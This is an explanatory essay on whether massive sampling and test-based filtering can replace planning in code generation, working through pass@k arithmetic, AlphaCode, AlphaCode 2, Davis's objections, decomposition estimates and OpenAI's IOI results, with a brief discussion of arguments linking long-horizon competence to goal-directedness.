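# Massive sampling and test-based filtering as a substitute for planning in code generation

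## How generating many programs and testing them works, and what it would have to replace

In generate-and-test programming, a language model writes many complete programs for one task, and the system runs each against tests and keeps those that pass. This works because a language model draws its output at random from a probability distribution, so repeating a request usually produces a different program. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI measured the effect with Codex, a GPT language model that they had trained further on public code from GitHub. A year later DeepMind's AlphaCode generated as many as a million programs for a single contest problem. Human programmers mostly choose an algorithm, a structure and the interfaces between the parts before they write the code. Whether sampling and testing can replace that planning depends on how often a model produces a correct program and whether the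 tests can distinguish it from incorrect ones.

### Coverage

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. In one problem, the prompt contains a function that splits a string into groups of three characters and moves the first character of each group to the end, so that "planet" becomes "lapetn". The model has to write a function that reverses this. A correct program can move the last character of each group back to the front or apply the encoding twice more. Applying it only once more returns "apltne", which is wrong. The largest Codex model wrote a program that passed the tests in about one of every 200 attempts.

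Each such program is a candidate, or sample. If every run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For the decoding task, each candidate has a p = 0.5% chance of being right, so 100 candidates give a 39% chance of at least one right program. For a harder task with p = 0.1%, that chance is 9.5% with 100 candidates (1 − 0.999^100), 63.2% with 1,000, and 99.995% with 10,000.

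| Candidates (k) | p = 0.5% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.001% | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0 |
| 100 | 39.4% | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 63.2% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 99.995% | 9.5% | 0 |

A tenfold drop in p requires a tenfold rise in k. When p is zero, (1 − 0)^k equals 1 for every k, and no number of attempts helps. A language model rarely gives a program a probability of exactly zero, and Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Monkeys* that any model with a non-zero probability for every sequence would solve everything with unlimited samples. In practice, the budget limits the number of samples. They drew 10,000 programs per contest problem from each of eight models in the Pythia family, which had seen little code in training, and not one program was correct. Ten thousand failures on a problem are compatible with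 a p of up to roughly 0.03%, but for anyone with that budget the difference from zero has no practical importance.

Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k candidates is correct. It grows more slowly than the table suggests because it averages over problems with very different values of p. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of contest problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. If p had been 0.02% for every problem, 10,000 samples would have solved 86% of them. Most of the problems must therefore have been far too hard for the model, and a few fairly easy.

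Measuring pass@k takes some care. An experimenter could draw k programs per problem and look for a success, but the result would vary widely from one draw to the next. Chen and colleagues generate a larger number n (200 in their paper), count the c correct programs, compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem and take the average. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the share of possible draws that contain no success. With one correct program among 200, half of all draws of 100 include it, so the estimate is 50%. A tempting shortcut is to put c/n in place of p in the simpler formula, which gives 39% for the same data. That looks right for a task whose true p is 1 in 200, but repeated experiments will often turn up no success at all and sometimes two or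 three. Over many repetitions the estimator averages the true 39%, and the shortcut only about 33%.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes this mistake when it explains the estimator with an example of 50 correct programs out of 200. It gives pass@10 as about 0.94, which is the shortcut's value, while the estimator gives 0.95. The estimator has stayed in use longer than the models it was made for, and *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on code generation by several cooperating models, still reports it as its main metric.

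Samples also have to differ from one another. A language model's temperature setting controls how far its output departs from the most probable one. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one mid-sized model was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred attempts.

### Selection

Generating a correct program among a thousand candidates is of little use without a way to select it. Selection means choosing which candidate to keep, or which few to submit, without knowing which are correct. For Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on self-contained functions, one sample solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems. Generating 100 samples and keeping the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%. Keeping one that passed the tests solved 77.5%. That last figure is coverage, because the same tests selected and graded the programs.

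A contest solver sees only a few example tests, the input-output pairs printed with the problem, while the judges hold back a larger hidden set. Chen and colleagues also tested Codex under these conditions, using APPS, a dataset of contest and interview problems. On the hardest problems, a single sample was correct 0.02% of the time, and 1,000 samples included at least one correct program for 3.23% of them. When they discarded every sample that failed the three example tests and submitted one of the survivors, they solved 3.04%, nearly as many as the full 1,000 samples had covered.

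The metric n@k is the share of problems solved when a system generates k candidates and may submit only n of them. Li, Choi and colleagues introduced it in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022). They note that pass@k is the special case in which n equals k, so it is an upper bound on n@k.

A better filter turns more of the coverage into correct final answers. If the only test of the decoding function were the two-letter string "ab", which the encoding leaves unchanged, a program that just returned its input would pass despite being wrong. Li and colleagues found that such false positives made up 30% or more of the programs that passed every test in earlier contest datasets, so the APPS figures probably overstate Codex's performance. Selecting a correct answer is harder with no tests at all. On mathematical word problems, Brown and colleagues raised coverage from 82.9%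 to 98.44% by going from 100 samples to 10,000, while the largest improvement in accuracy with majority voting or a scoring model was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

### Independent samples, revision and evolution

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k holds only for independent sampling, in which no run uses information from another. People do not program this way; Li and colleagues describe contestants who debug, fix and rerun a program many times before submitting it. Chen and colleagues write that drawing many samples and keeping one that passes approximates this process, and DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* presents the automated system as a replacement for the contestant's trial and error.

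The approximation doesn't account for information from failed attempts. In revision with execution feedback, the system returns the failed test or the error message to the model, which then changes its program. The chance of success can therefore change from one attempt to the next. It may rise, or it may fall if the model keeps using a bad approach. In evolutionary search, the method used by Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), the system keeps the highest-scoring programs and prompts a model for variations on them over many generations.

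Many current systems combine independent sampling with revision based on feedback. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop. When Brown and colleagues sampled from such an agent, they counted its entire exchange with its tools as one sample. The samples were independent of each other, but within each one the agent could read files, edit code and react to the results.

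### What planning is, and where it can sit

Planning, or lookahead, means choosing an approach or structure by its expected consequences before writing the code that depends on it. In "Backspace", one of AlphaCode's contest problems, the task is to decide whether typing one string, with some key presses replaced by the backspace key, can produce another. Each string can have up to 100,000 letters, and the program must finish within two seconds. A contestant who thinks of trying every combination of key presses sees that there could be as many as 2^100,000 of them and rejects the idea before writing any code. A sampling system can write that program, run it, and discard it when it exceeds the time limit, finding out by running the program what the contestant predicted.

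This makes planning sound absent from sampling, but a system that appears only to sample can contain it in three places.

The method depends on a trained model. AlphaCode's programs are often about 20 lines long, according to *A short comment on AlphaCode*. Twenty lines of 30 characters allow more than 10^1,180 different strings, and a million random ones would not include a correct program. A model whose samples are correct 0.1% of the time has therefore done nearly all of the narrowing before the first test runs. In *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, Aaronson explains that one of AlphaCode's problems requires seeing that a story about singers asks for positive whole-number solutions to a system of linear equations, then finding a trick that avoids the usual slow method, then coding it. He was astounded even though he knew about the million candidates. A reader cannot tell from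 the program alone whether the model weighed any alternatives or recombined solutions from its training data.

A model can also plan in the text it writes before the code. A reasoning model is a language model trained through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers, and there it can compare algorithms and reject some. Each of a hundred samples from a reasoning model then contains a plan as well as a program, so a high pass@100 is no evidence that planning was unnecessary. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists longer reasoning, repeated sampling, search with planning, and verifiers under separate headings. This is a fair way to sort techniques, but a working system may use all of them at once.

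The remaining place for planning is outside the model, in the decomposition and the tests that people or other agents supply. Chen and colleagues made up tasks by chaining simple string operations, such as converting to lowercase and then removing every third character, and found that each further operation cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of two to three. At that rate, ten more operations multiply the number of samples needed by between about 1,000 and 59,000. Splitting the task can greatly reduce that number. Suppose a program has two parts, each with p = 0.1%, and success on one is independent of success on the other. Sampling the whole program takes about a million attempts on average. With separate tests for each part, it takes about 1,000 attempts per part, or 2,000 in all. But somebody must first decide where to split the program and what each part should do, which is planning by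 the definition above.

Sampling can then be said to substitute for planning if drawing more samples recovers what is lost when planning is removed from one of these places and the rest is left unchanged. If an outline raises p from 0.1% to 20%, then 223 samples without the outline do as well as one sample with it, provided that the tests can find the right program among them. If p without the outline is one in a trillion, making up the difference would take too many samples to be practical. Even 223 programs may cost more to generate than one good outline. A plan may also make the code easier to extend, and filtering with tests will not restore that benefit because the tests check only the program's behaviour.

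### The dispute over goals

Some writers on AI risk see this as more than a question of programming technique. Nate Soares, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), argues that succeeding at long tasks is more or less the same thing as pursuing goals. One of his examples is a novel large-scale engineering project, which requires bringing about a particular outcome despite surprises. He reasons that a system that switched targets at each obstacle would fail, so one that succeeds must keep returning to the same target. He calls this "wanting" in the behaviourist sense and makes no claim about what goes on inside the system. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, repeats the argument and calls long-horizon problem-solving "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior".

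Generate-and-filter systems look like a counterexample to the claim that solving programming problems requires planning. A script samples programs and deletes those that fail the tests. If none pass, it returns nothing and does not try another approach. Proponents of "tool AI" made a similar argument earlier, that software can score and display candidate answers and leave all action to a person. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes this argument in order to dispute it.

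AlphaCode is a weaker reply to Soares than it looks. His claim is about obstacles that turn up along the way, which he treats as a matter of degree, and writing a 20-line program to pass a fixed set of tests involves none. The counterexample would be strong only if independent sampling kept working for software large enough that early choices cause trouble later. Where people supply the parts and the tests, one can also answer that those people still hold the long-term goal. Similarly, a critical review under Soares's post lists keeping humans in the loop as a way to avoid building systems that hold such goals at all.

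Few measurements bear on the argument. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that agents' scores on a simple test of adaptability correlate at r = 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software. This fits Soares's view, but stronger models tend to do better at everything, which would also produce such a correlation.

Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, takes "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes favoured outcomes more likely. A sampler doesn't fit that description, because it draws from the same distribution however badly its earlier samples did. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who spoke on the podcast AXRP (2021), calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible plans or actions according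 to some objective, and he adds that a selection criterion becomes "an objective of sorts". On that view, a sampler and its tests, taken as one system, have the objective of passing the tests.

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of optimisation. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on it and discard it, and only the final output counts. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path, and each decision changes which later decisions are possible. Demski calls the filter the most basic kind of selection and a weak one, because it allows only one iteration; natural selection is much stronger because it repeats. So filtering for a target is a limited form of optimisation, but it lacks the steering that Soares describes. A coding agent that keeps revising its program until the tests pass does some of that steering.

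Planning can involve selection as well as control. Demski observes that the best-known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it, as chess programs do. *Control vs Selection*, a later essay on the same idea, gives the example of comparing blueprints before building a house. This kind of planning selects among options using predictions, so it is limited by how good those predictions are. Generate-and-test selects among finished houses, which is practical when a house takes seconds to build and inspect. Demski's general rule is that the fewer resources it takes to evaluate an option, the less control a system needs. When evaluation takes too many resources, the system has to commit to one option and try to make it good. A contest program runs against its tests in seconds, but a full candidate for a browser or a compiler may take days to write, and a bad interface may show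 up only after hundreds of other files depend on it.

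## AlphaCode: a million programs for each contest problem

DeepMind announced AlphaCode in February 2022 and described it in *Science* that December. The researchers tested it in simulated contests on Codeforces, a website whose contests draw tens of thousands of entrants. A contest problem describes a task over several paragraphs, often as a story, and the contestant has to devise a fast enough algorithm and code it. Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, said in a comment published by DeepMind that he had been sceptical because even simple problems often require inventing the algorithm, which he considers the most difficult part. AlphaCode has no separate step for inventing the algorithm, and its model writes each program without any written reasoning beforehand. The system generates up to a million programs per problem and submits at most ten.

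### The pipeline

Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 715 gigabytes of public code from GitHub. Their largest model had 41 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on CodeContests, a dataset of 13,328 contest problems with an average of hundreds of correct and incorrect human submissions per problem. Above each problem they put a header with its difficulty rating, tags naming useful techniques, the programming language of the submission, and whether the submission was correct. Ratings run from 800 for the easiest problems to 3500. Common tags include "greedy", for algorithms that take the best-looking option at every step, and "dp", for dynamic programming, which builds an answer from stored answers to smaller versions of the problem.

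Training on GitHub code helped more than drawing 100 times as many samples. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on GitHub code solved 12.4% of the 117 validation problems, which the researchers used while designing the system, with 1,000 samples per problem. Without the GitHub training, the same model solved 10.5% with 100,000 samples per problem. Copying doesn't explain these results. All the training data is older than the validation problems, and when the researchers tested one stored solution from every training problem on the validation problems, none of the solutions worked. They also analyzed 50 programs that AlphaCode had written and found no core logic copied from the fine-tuning data. The programs and the training data shared mostly routine code for reading the input.

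The fine-tuning has a feature that suits sampling. A language model normally learns by raising the probability of every human solution in its training data, common or eccentric. A contest requires only one correct program, so Li and colleagues adapted an objective called GOLD, under which each training step changes the parameters in proportion to

Σ w(s) ∇ log P(s), with w(s) = max(√P(s), 0.05).

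Here s is a token (a few characters of text), P(s) is the probability the model already gives it, and ∇ log P(s) is the direction of change in the model's parameters that makes the token more likely. A token with a probability of 0.64 has a weight of 0.8, and a very unlikely one has a weight of 0.05. The model therefore learns mainly from solutions close to those it would already write.

For a new problem, half of the prompts specify Python and half C++. Contestants cannot see the problem's true rating and tags during a contest, so the system fills the prompt's header with a random rating between 800 and 3500 and random tags from the 50 most popular combinations. The header always requests a correct solution. The system has to generate this many programs quickly, so the researchers chose an architecture that produced 4.74 samples per second on each chip. A version with standard attention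 layers had about the same solve rate but produced only 0.37 samples per second.

The system then runs every program on the example tests. With the largest model, 0.73% of the samples passed on average, which leaves about 7,300 out of a million. The pass rate varied widely between problems. Hardly any samples passed on almost two-thirds of them, and none passed on 8%. Many of the programs that pass are still wrong, since a validation problem has only 1.5 example tests on average.

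Ten programs drawn at random from thousands of survivors could include several that do the same thing, so AlphaCode first clusters the survivors by behaviour. A second model, trained to write test inputs, generates 50 new ones from the problem description. These inputs come without correct outputs, and some may break the problem's own rules, but they are still useful because the system only compares programs with one another. It runs up to 8,192 survivors on the 50 inputs and puts those with identical outputs into the same cluster. It then submits one program from each cluster, from largest to smallest, up to a limit of ten. Li and colleagues found that this order worked best, perhaps because correct programs tend to behave alike while incorrect ones can be wrong in many ways.

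### Random tags and the choice of algorithm

A person who decides that a problem calls for dynamic programming has made a plan. AlphaCode replaces that decision with random tags. The model writes one sample under the tag "greedy" and another under "dp", and the tests eliminate the samples that fail.

The tags affect which algorithm the model writes. In the problem "Gregor and Cryptography", the input is a prime number P of at least 5, and the program must find two different numbers between 2 and P that leave the same remainder when they divide P. The pair 2 and P − 1 always works, because both leave a remainder of 1. Of 2,048 samples with the tag "brute force", 9 solved the problem, 3 of them by printing this pair without a search. With the tag "number theory", 29 solved it, 12 of them without a search.

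On this problem, the better tag helped about as much as drawing three times as many samples. Across the validation set, though, trying approaches at random seems to have worked as well as knowing the right category. The 1-billion-parameter model solved 13.5% of problems from 1,024 samples when each sample had its own random tags and 13.3% when every sample had the true ones, a difference of less than one problem. When the researchers drew one random set of tags for a problem and used it for every sample, the figure fell to 11.9%.

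A tag gives a vaguer hint than a real plan does. Li and colleagues also rewrote five problems so that the text stated the algorithm. In "Mocha and Math", the solver starts with a sequence of numbers and may repeatedly choose a stretch of it and combine each number there with the number in the mirrored position, using the bitwise AND operation. The task is to make the largest number as small as possible, and the best achievable value is the AND of all the numbers. When they rewrote the problem to ask for that value directly, the share of correct samples rose from 12% to 56%. Across the five problems, the increase ranged from threefold to ninetyfold.

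A system without the insight therefore has to draw between 3 and 90 times as many samples to do equally well, which is feasible for a system that can draw a million. But the small model in this experiment solved even the hardest of the five original versions about once in 600 attempts. The experiment doesn't measure how many extra samples would make up for the missing insight on a problem where the model never finds the right idea.

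Even with random tags, the samples follow the problem statement closely and vary mostly in how they try to satisfy it. One rewritten problem asked for the largest product of two neighbouring numbers, and 17.1% of samples were correct. When the researchers changed the text to ask for the smallest product, only 0.1% of samples solved the original problem.

### Solve rates and scaling

The largest model solved 40 of the 117 validation problems (34.2%) with ten submissions from a million samples, written as 10@1M. At 10@100k, it solved 29.6% of the 165 test problems, which Codeforces published later. Li and colleagues reported the following validation results for different models and numbers of samples, always with ten submissions.

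| Samples per problem | 1 billion parameters | 9 billion | 41 billion | 41 billion with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.4% | 16.9% | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 17.3% | 22.6% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 21.5% | 27.1% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 24.2% | 30.1% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

The growth is roughly log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in samples adds a similar number of percentage points. For the largest model without clustering, the three increases are 7.0, 4.3 and 3.6 points, so the gains shrink somewhat. One would expect such growth if the problems' values of p were spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, because a correct program is likely to appear once the number of samples exceeds about 1/p. If 5% of the problems have a p between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, and another 5% between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, each tenfold increase adds another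 5%.

Further progress by sampling alone would therefore take a great deal of compute. At 3.6 points per tenfold increase in samples, going from 34.2% to 50% would take about 25 billion samples per problem, even if the gain from each tenfold increase stopped shrinking.

A better model gains more from each increase in samples. The 9-billion and 41-billion-parameter models solved the same share of problems at 1,000 samples, but the larger model was 1.7 percentage points ahead at a million. The smallest model needed a million samples to roughly match the largest model with 10,000, so making the model 37 times larger had about the same effect as taking nearly a hundred times as many samples. Clustering had the same effect as taking ten times as many samples for the largest model, which solved 31.8% of problems either with clustering and 100,000 samples or without clustering and a million. For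 the smallest model, clustering added four points at a million samples and nothing at 1,000.

Even with clustering, the solve rate remained far below pass@k, which only perfect selection would reach. In the first contest run, for example, the system failed to solve a problem with the lowest difficulty rating, 800, within ten submissions. The researchers then repeated the selection twice, each time shuffling the same samples and clustering them with new inputs, and let the system continue past ten submissions. It solved the problem after 345 wrong submissions in one run and after 7 in the other, so the samples had included at least one correct program from the start.

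Li and colleagues tested AlphaCode in simulated runs of ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average, 54.3% of participants did better than AlphaCode, putting it slightly below the median. The researchers estimated its rating at 1238, higher than that of 72% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. With no limit on submissions, its average position improved to the top 48.8%, but it made 28.8 submissions per solved problem instead of 2.4. They assumed that 7,500 specialised chips would generate samples throughout each contest.

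Most of the solved problems were easy. In the first run, AlphaCode solved 15 problems within ten submissions, 12 of which were rated 1100 or less. On the test set with 100,000 samples, the largest model solved 69.5% of problems rated 800 to 1100, 20.6% of those rated 1600 to 1900, and none of those rated 3200 or more. Where a problem allowed several right answers, the researchers also gave the filter help that a live contestant would not have, by replacing the printed example output with the one that most human solutions gave. This affected about five of the problems that AlphaCode solved.

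### AlphaCode 2

In December 2023, Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* described a successor that kept the sequence of sampling, filtering and clustering but replaced the models with versions of Gemini Pro, one of the company's general-purpose language models. The team fine-tuned Gemini Pro on about 15,000 problems with 30 million human programs, and then on a smaller, higher-quality set. They varied the training settings to produce a family of models and divided the samples equally among them, because they considered diversity essential for hard problems. All samples were now in C++, and each had its own random temperature, tags and rating.

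The example tests removed about 95% of the samples, leaving an average of 50,000 programs per problem. The system grouped these by behaviour and kept the ten largest clusters. A second fine-tuned Gemini model then estimated the probability that each program was correct, and the system submitted the highest-scoring program from each cluster. The original AlphaCode had no model trained to estimate correctness at this stage.

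On 77 problems from 12 contests, AlphaCode 2 solved 43% with a million samples and ten submissions per problem, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. Google DeepMind estimates that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of participants on average, and that the original would have done better than 46%. These estimates include simulated time penalties, which assume the system works through the problems from easy to hard and finishes sampling for the last one after two hours.

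AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples to match its predecessor's performance with a million. Its solve rate also grew roughly log-linearly with the number of samples. No breakdown separates the effects of the stronger model, the better data and the scoring model, but a scoring model can only choose among programs that have already been generated, so much of the gain must come from better samples. The team still used a million samples because that raised the solve rate further, though the gain in efficiency could be evidence that massive sampling matters less. They also acknowledged that the system needed a lot of trial and error and was too costly to run at scale.

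### Davis's objections

Ernest Davis, a computer science professor, published *A short comment on AlphaCode* the month the system was announced. He called AlphaCode an astonishing accomplishment, but wrote that it involved "a substantial component of monkeys typing Hamlet". He thought the monkeys were remarkably well trained, but that AlphaCode still needed a great many of them. He concluded that the system depends completely on the supplied examples and that the number of samples it needs probably grows exponentially with program length.

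Davis argued that human contestants could usually manage without examples, with a little more work, while AlphaCode's success rate would drop by a factor of about 100. AlphaCode's model reads the examples in the prompt, and its filter runs programs against them. Removing the examples from the prompt had a modest effect, lowering the solve rate of the 1-billion-parameter model with 1,024 samples from 13.75% to 10.42%.

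Without the filter, the losses are much larger. When Li and colleagues picked ten samples at random, the solve rate stayed flat however many samples they generated, because ten random picks from a million are no better than generating only ten. Codex's results on APPS provide a check on Davis's factor of 100. On introductory problems, a single unfiltered sample solved 4.14%, while a single program chosen from 1,000 using the example tests solved 22.78%, a factor of 5.5. The factor was 19 for interview problems and about 150 for competition problems. Davis's figure is about right for hard problems but too high for easy ones, where an unfiltered sample is more likely to be correct.

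AlphaCode could cluster programs without any examples, because it writes the extra inputs itself, but Li and colleagues don't include that method in their comparison. More than 99% of samples fail the examples, so the largest clusters would probably contain programs that fail in the same simple way. AlphaCode cannot produce the correct output for a given input, so it depends on the contest's organisers to supply it. AlphaCode 2 still has this dependence. Google DeepMind writes that the system relies heavily on filtering out obviously bad samples, and that it scored above the 90th percentile when people specified additional properties to filter on.

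In March 2022, Davis added that every problem he had looked at used the same input format, with the number of test cases on the first line, and that he suspected AlphaCode might break if the format changed. Li and colleagues did not test a new format, but they found that removing the section that specifies the input and output cut the solve rate from 13.75% to 4.81%, a larger drop than from removing either the story or the examples. The model must therefore get a good deal of information from the specification, but this result doesn't show whether it could follow an unfamiliar one.

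### The arithmetic of program length

Davis's second point is a rough extrapolation, which he says only an experiment could confirm. AlphaCode needed a million samples to solve 34% of problems whose solutions are about 20 lines long. A 200-line program, about the length of a typical second-year computer science assignment, might then require 10^60 samples. TechTalks' *What DeepMind's AlphaCode is and isn't* repeats the estimate and contrasts AlphaCode's method with that of human programmers, who use intuition to direct their limited resources towards the right solution.

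The calculation treats a 200-line program as ten stretches of 20 lines. If each stretch comes out right once in 10^6 attempts, independently of the rest, then all ten come out right together once in

(10^6)^10 = 10^60

attempts. Expressed per line, the chance of success is 10^(−6/20), or about 0.5. The estimate therefore amounts to assuming that the model gets each line right half of the time.

Now let someone divide the program into ten 20-line parts and write tests for each. The system can sample the first part until a version passes, keep it, and go on to the second. The expected total is

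10 × 10^6 = 10^7.

The exponential has disappeared because a correct part no longer has to appear in the same sample as nine other correct parts. But the expected total still depends heavily on the size of the parts. With parts of L lines, it is (200/L) × 10^(0.3L).

| Lines per part | Parts to specify and test | Expected samples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 10^60 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 × 10^30 |
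| 40 | 5 | 5 × 10^12 |
| 20 | 10 | 10^7 |
| 10 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 40 | about 1,300 |

Dividing the program in half is almost useless. Sampling becomes trivial with 40 pieces, but whoever defines 40 five-line pieces and their tests has done most of the programming. Decomposition uses planning to reduce the number of samples needed, and in this example ten specifications reduce it by a factor of 10^53.

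The figure of 10^7 is an average for a system that can keep sampling each part until it succeeds. With a fixed budget of a million samples per part, each part has a 63% chance of success, but the chance that all ten succeed is only 1%. A 90% chance of completing the program takes about 4.6 million samples per part, or 46 million in all. That is still feasible, so the comparison holds with a fixed budget. It depends more on the assumptions that the parts are equally difficult, that their successes are independent, that the tests are reliable, and that the model stays the same.

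Contest problems plainly differ in difficulty. AlphaCode solved 21.0% of the validation problems with a thousand samples per problem and 34.2% with a million, so most of the problems it solved with a million needed no more than a thousand. About two-thirds of the problems remained unsolved after a million. The number of samples needed for a 20-line program varies from problem to problem. The correct answer to "Gregor and Cryptography" fits on one line, yet only about one in 70 samples was correct with the helpful tag.

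This also affects the decomposed program. If each of the ten parts were as hard as a random validation problem, AlphaCode would solve all ten with a probability of 0.342^10, or one in 46,000. Even if every part were as easy as the test problems rated 800 to 1100, the chance would be under 3%. Testing the parts separately makes the total number of samples the sum of the numbers needed for each part, but only if the model can solve every part. A good decomposition therefore has to produce parts that are easier than typical contest problems, and the planner may have to divide a part again when sampling fails.

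Success on one line also isn't independent of success on the others. Once a sample for "Mocha and Math" starts to combine all the numbers with AND, the remaining lines are routine. If the choice of algorithm were the only thing that could go wrong, a long program would need no more samples than a short one. The estimate of 10^60 is therefore too pessimistic for programs organised around one idea. It may be close for a series of unrelated steps, since Codex's pass rate on chained string operations fell exponentially, at a rate per operation close to the one Davis assumed per line. AlphaCode could not test this because its output was limited to 768 tokens, which is fewer than four tokens per line for a 200-line program.

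The ten-part calculation also assumes that a part that passes its tests is correct. AlphaCode's example tests are far less reliable than that, and often let through thousands of programs, many of them wrong. If each accepted part had a 90% chance of being right, the assembled program would work 35% of the time. Keeping ten candidates for each part would not help much if only the whole program could be judged, because there would be 10^10 ways to combine them. Weak tests thus bring back the multiplication that decomposition was supposed to remove. The tests also have to cover what the parts expect from one another, and knowing that in advance takes planning.

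The last assumption, that the model is fixed, held for less than two years. If AlphaCode 2 needs 100 samples where AlphaCode needed a million, the same calculation gives 100^10, or 10^20, samples for the whole 200-line program and 1,000 for ten separate parts. 10^20 is still far too many samples to generate, but it corresponds to a model that gets each line right 79% of the time instead of 50%. A model that got each line right 99% of the time would write all 200 lines correctly in 13% of its samples, without splitting the program into parts.

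## The International Olympiad in Informatics, 2024 to 2026: hand-built selection and learned reasoning

AlphaCode made up for bad algorithm choices by drawing more samples. OpenAI's o1, which the company calls the first large reasoning model, can reject a bad choice in its chain of thought before it writes any code. OpenAI and NVIDIA have since tested systems built on such models with problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). Their results give some idea of how much sampling and selection a contest system still needs when every sample can contain a plan.

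The IOI is a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Contestants get ten hours over two days to solve six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem is divided into subtasks with different limits on the input, so a program too slow for the full problem can still earn points on small inputs. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their score on each subtask is the best from any submission. A system can therefore earn points from several partly correct programs. The feedback after each submission shows which subtasks the program solved.

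### o1-ioi at the 2024 olympiad

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, OpenAI's 2024 entry. OpenAI continued o1's reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems and taught the model to write C++ in the format the IOI requires. The model could compile and run code while it reasoned, so a single sample might include several tested drafts. OpenAI built a pipeline around the model that was much like AlphaCode's.

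People divided up the work. Following the olympiad's scoring guide, the researchers prepared a separate version of each problem for each subtask, leaving out everything about the other subtasks. The model then wrote 10,000 programs per subtask. (The paper's account of the live contest puts the number at 10,000 per problem, which would be several times fewer.)

The model also wrote C++ programs to generate random test inputs for a subtask, and other programs, called validators, to check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it, and stopped at 256 inputs. It then clustered the programs by their outputs, as AlphaCode did, but without most of the illegal inputs that AlphaCode used.

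Each program received a score from a learned scoring function, with deductions for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the example tests. The system then ranked the clusters by

mean score of the cluster's programs − a penalty for each submission already made from it.

The penalty makes the system switch to another cluster when a promising one keeps failing. The researchers set the weights by random search, simulating the submission process on problems from earlier olympiads.

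The system took the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest, and each time submitted the best program from the best cluster. It stopped working on a subtask once it had full marks. It also used solved subtasks to filter candidates for harder ones. The generated inputs came without correct outputs, but an accepted program could supply them for the inputs its subtask allowed. If a harder subtask allowed all of those inputs too, the system discarded any candidate for it whose outputs on them differed from the accepted program's.

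In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile. Fifty random submissions per problem would have earned 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection step, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The samples therefore included enough good programs for a gold medal, but the pipeline failed to select most of them. It recovered 57 of the 206 points between random choice and 10,000 submissions, or 28%. The 10,000-submission score relies on the olympiad's hidden tests to filter programs, an option no contestant has.

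OpenAI simulated Codeforces contests, as DeepMind had done. The extra training raised the model's rating from 1673 to 1807. The simplest filter, which rejected every program that failed the example tests, raised it to 2092, and the full pipeline raised it to 2214. That filter added 285 points, more than the extra training and the rest of the pipeline combined.

### o3

OpenAI trained its next reasoning model, o3, with much more reinforcement learning. In a retrospective test on the same six IOI problems, the researchers dropped the clusters, the tuned weights and the separate prompts for subtasks. They gave o3 the original problem statement, drew 1,024 samples per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation, which kept them within the normal limit on submissions. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold threshold. The contest took place after the model's training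 data ended, and the researchers searched that data for the problems and found none.

This score is higher than o1-ioi's with 10,000 submissions per problem, so the improvement almost certainly comes from better samples and not just from better choices among them. OpenAI attributes this to o3 having learned to do some of the pipeline's work in its own chain of thought. When a solution is hard to verify, o3 often writes a second program that is slow but simple, and compares the two programs' outputs. In one of OpenAI's examples, o3 generates random strings of one to four letters, using only a and b, and runs its fast solution and a brute-force one on each. The test would have printed any input on which the two disagreed, but they agreed on all of them.

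A brute-force program can produce the correct outputs for new inputs, which AlphaCode lacked, as long as the inputs are small enough for it to handle. The filtering also happens within a single sample, so the model sees the result while it can still change its algorithm. However, if the model misreads the problem, the brute-force program and the solution may contain the same mistake, and tests on four-letter strings cannot show that a solution is too slow for large inputs.

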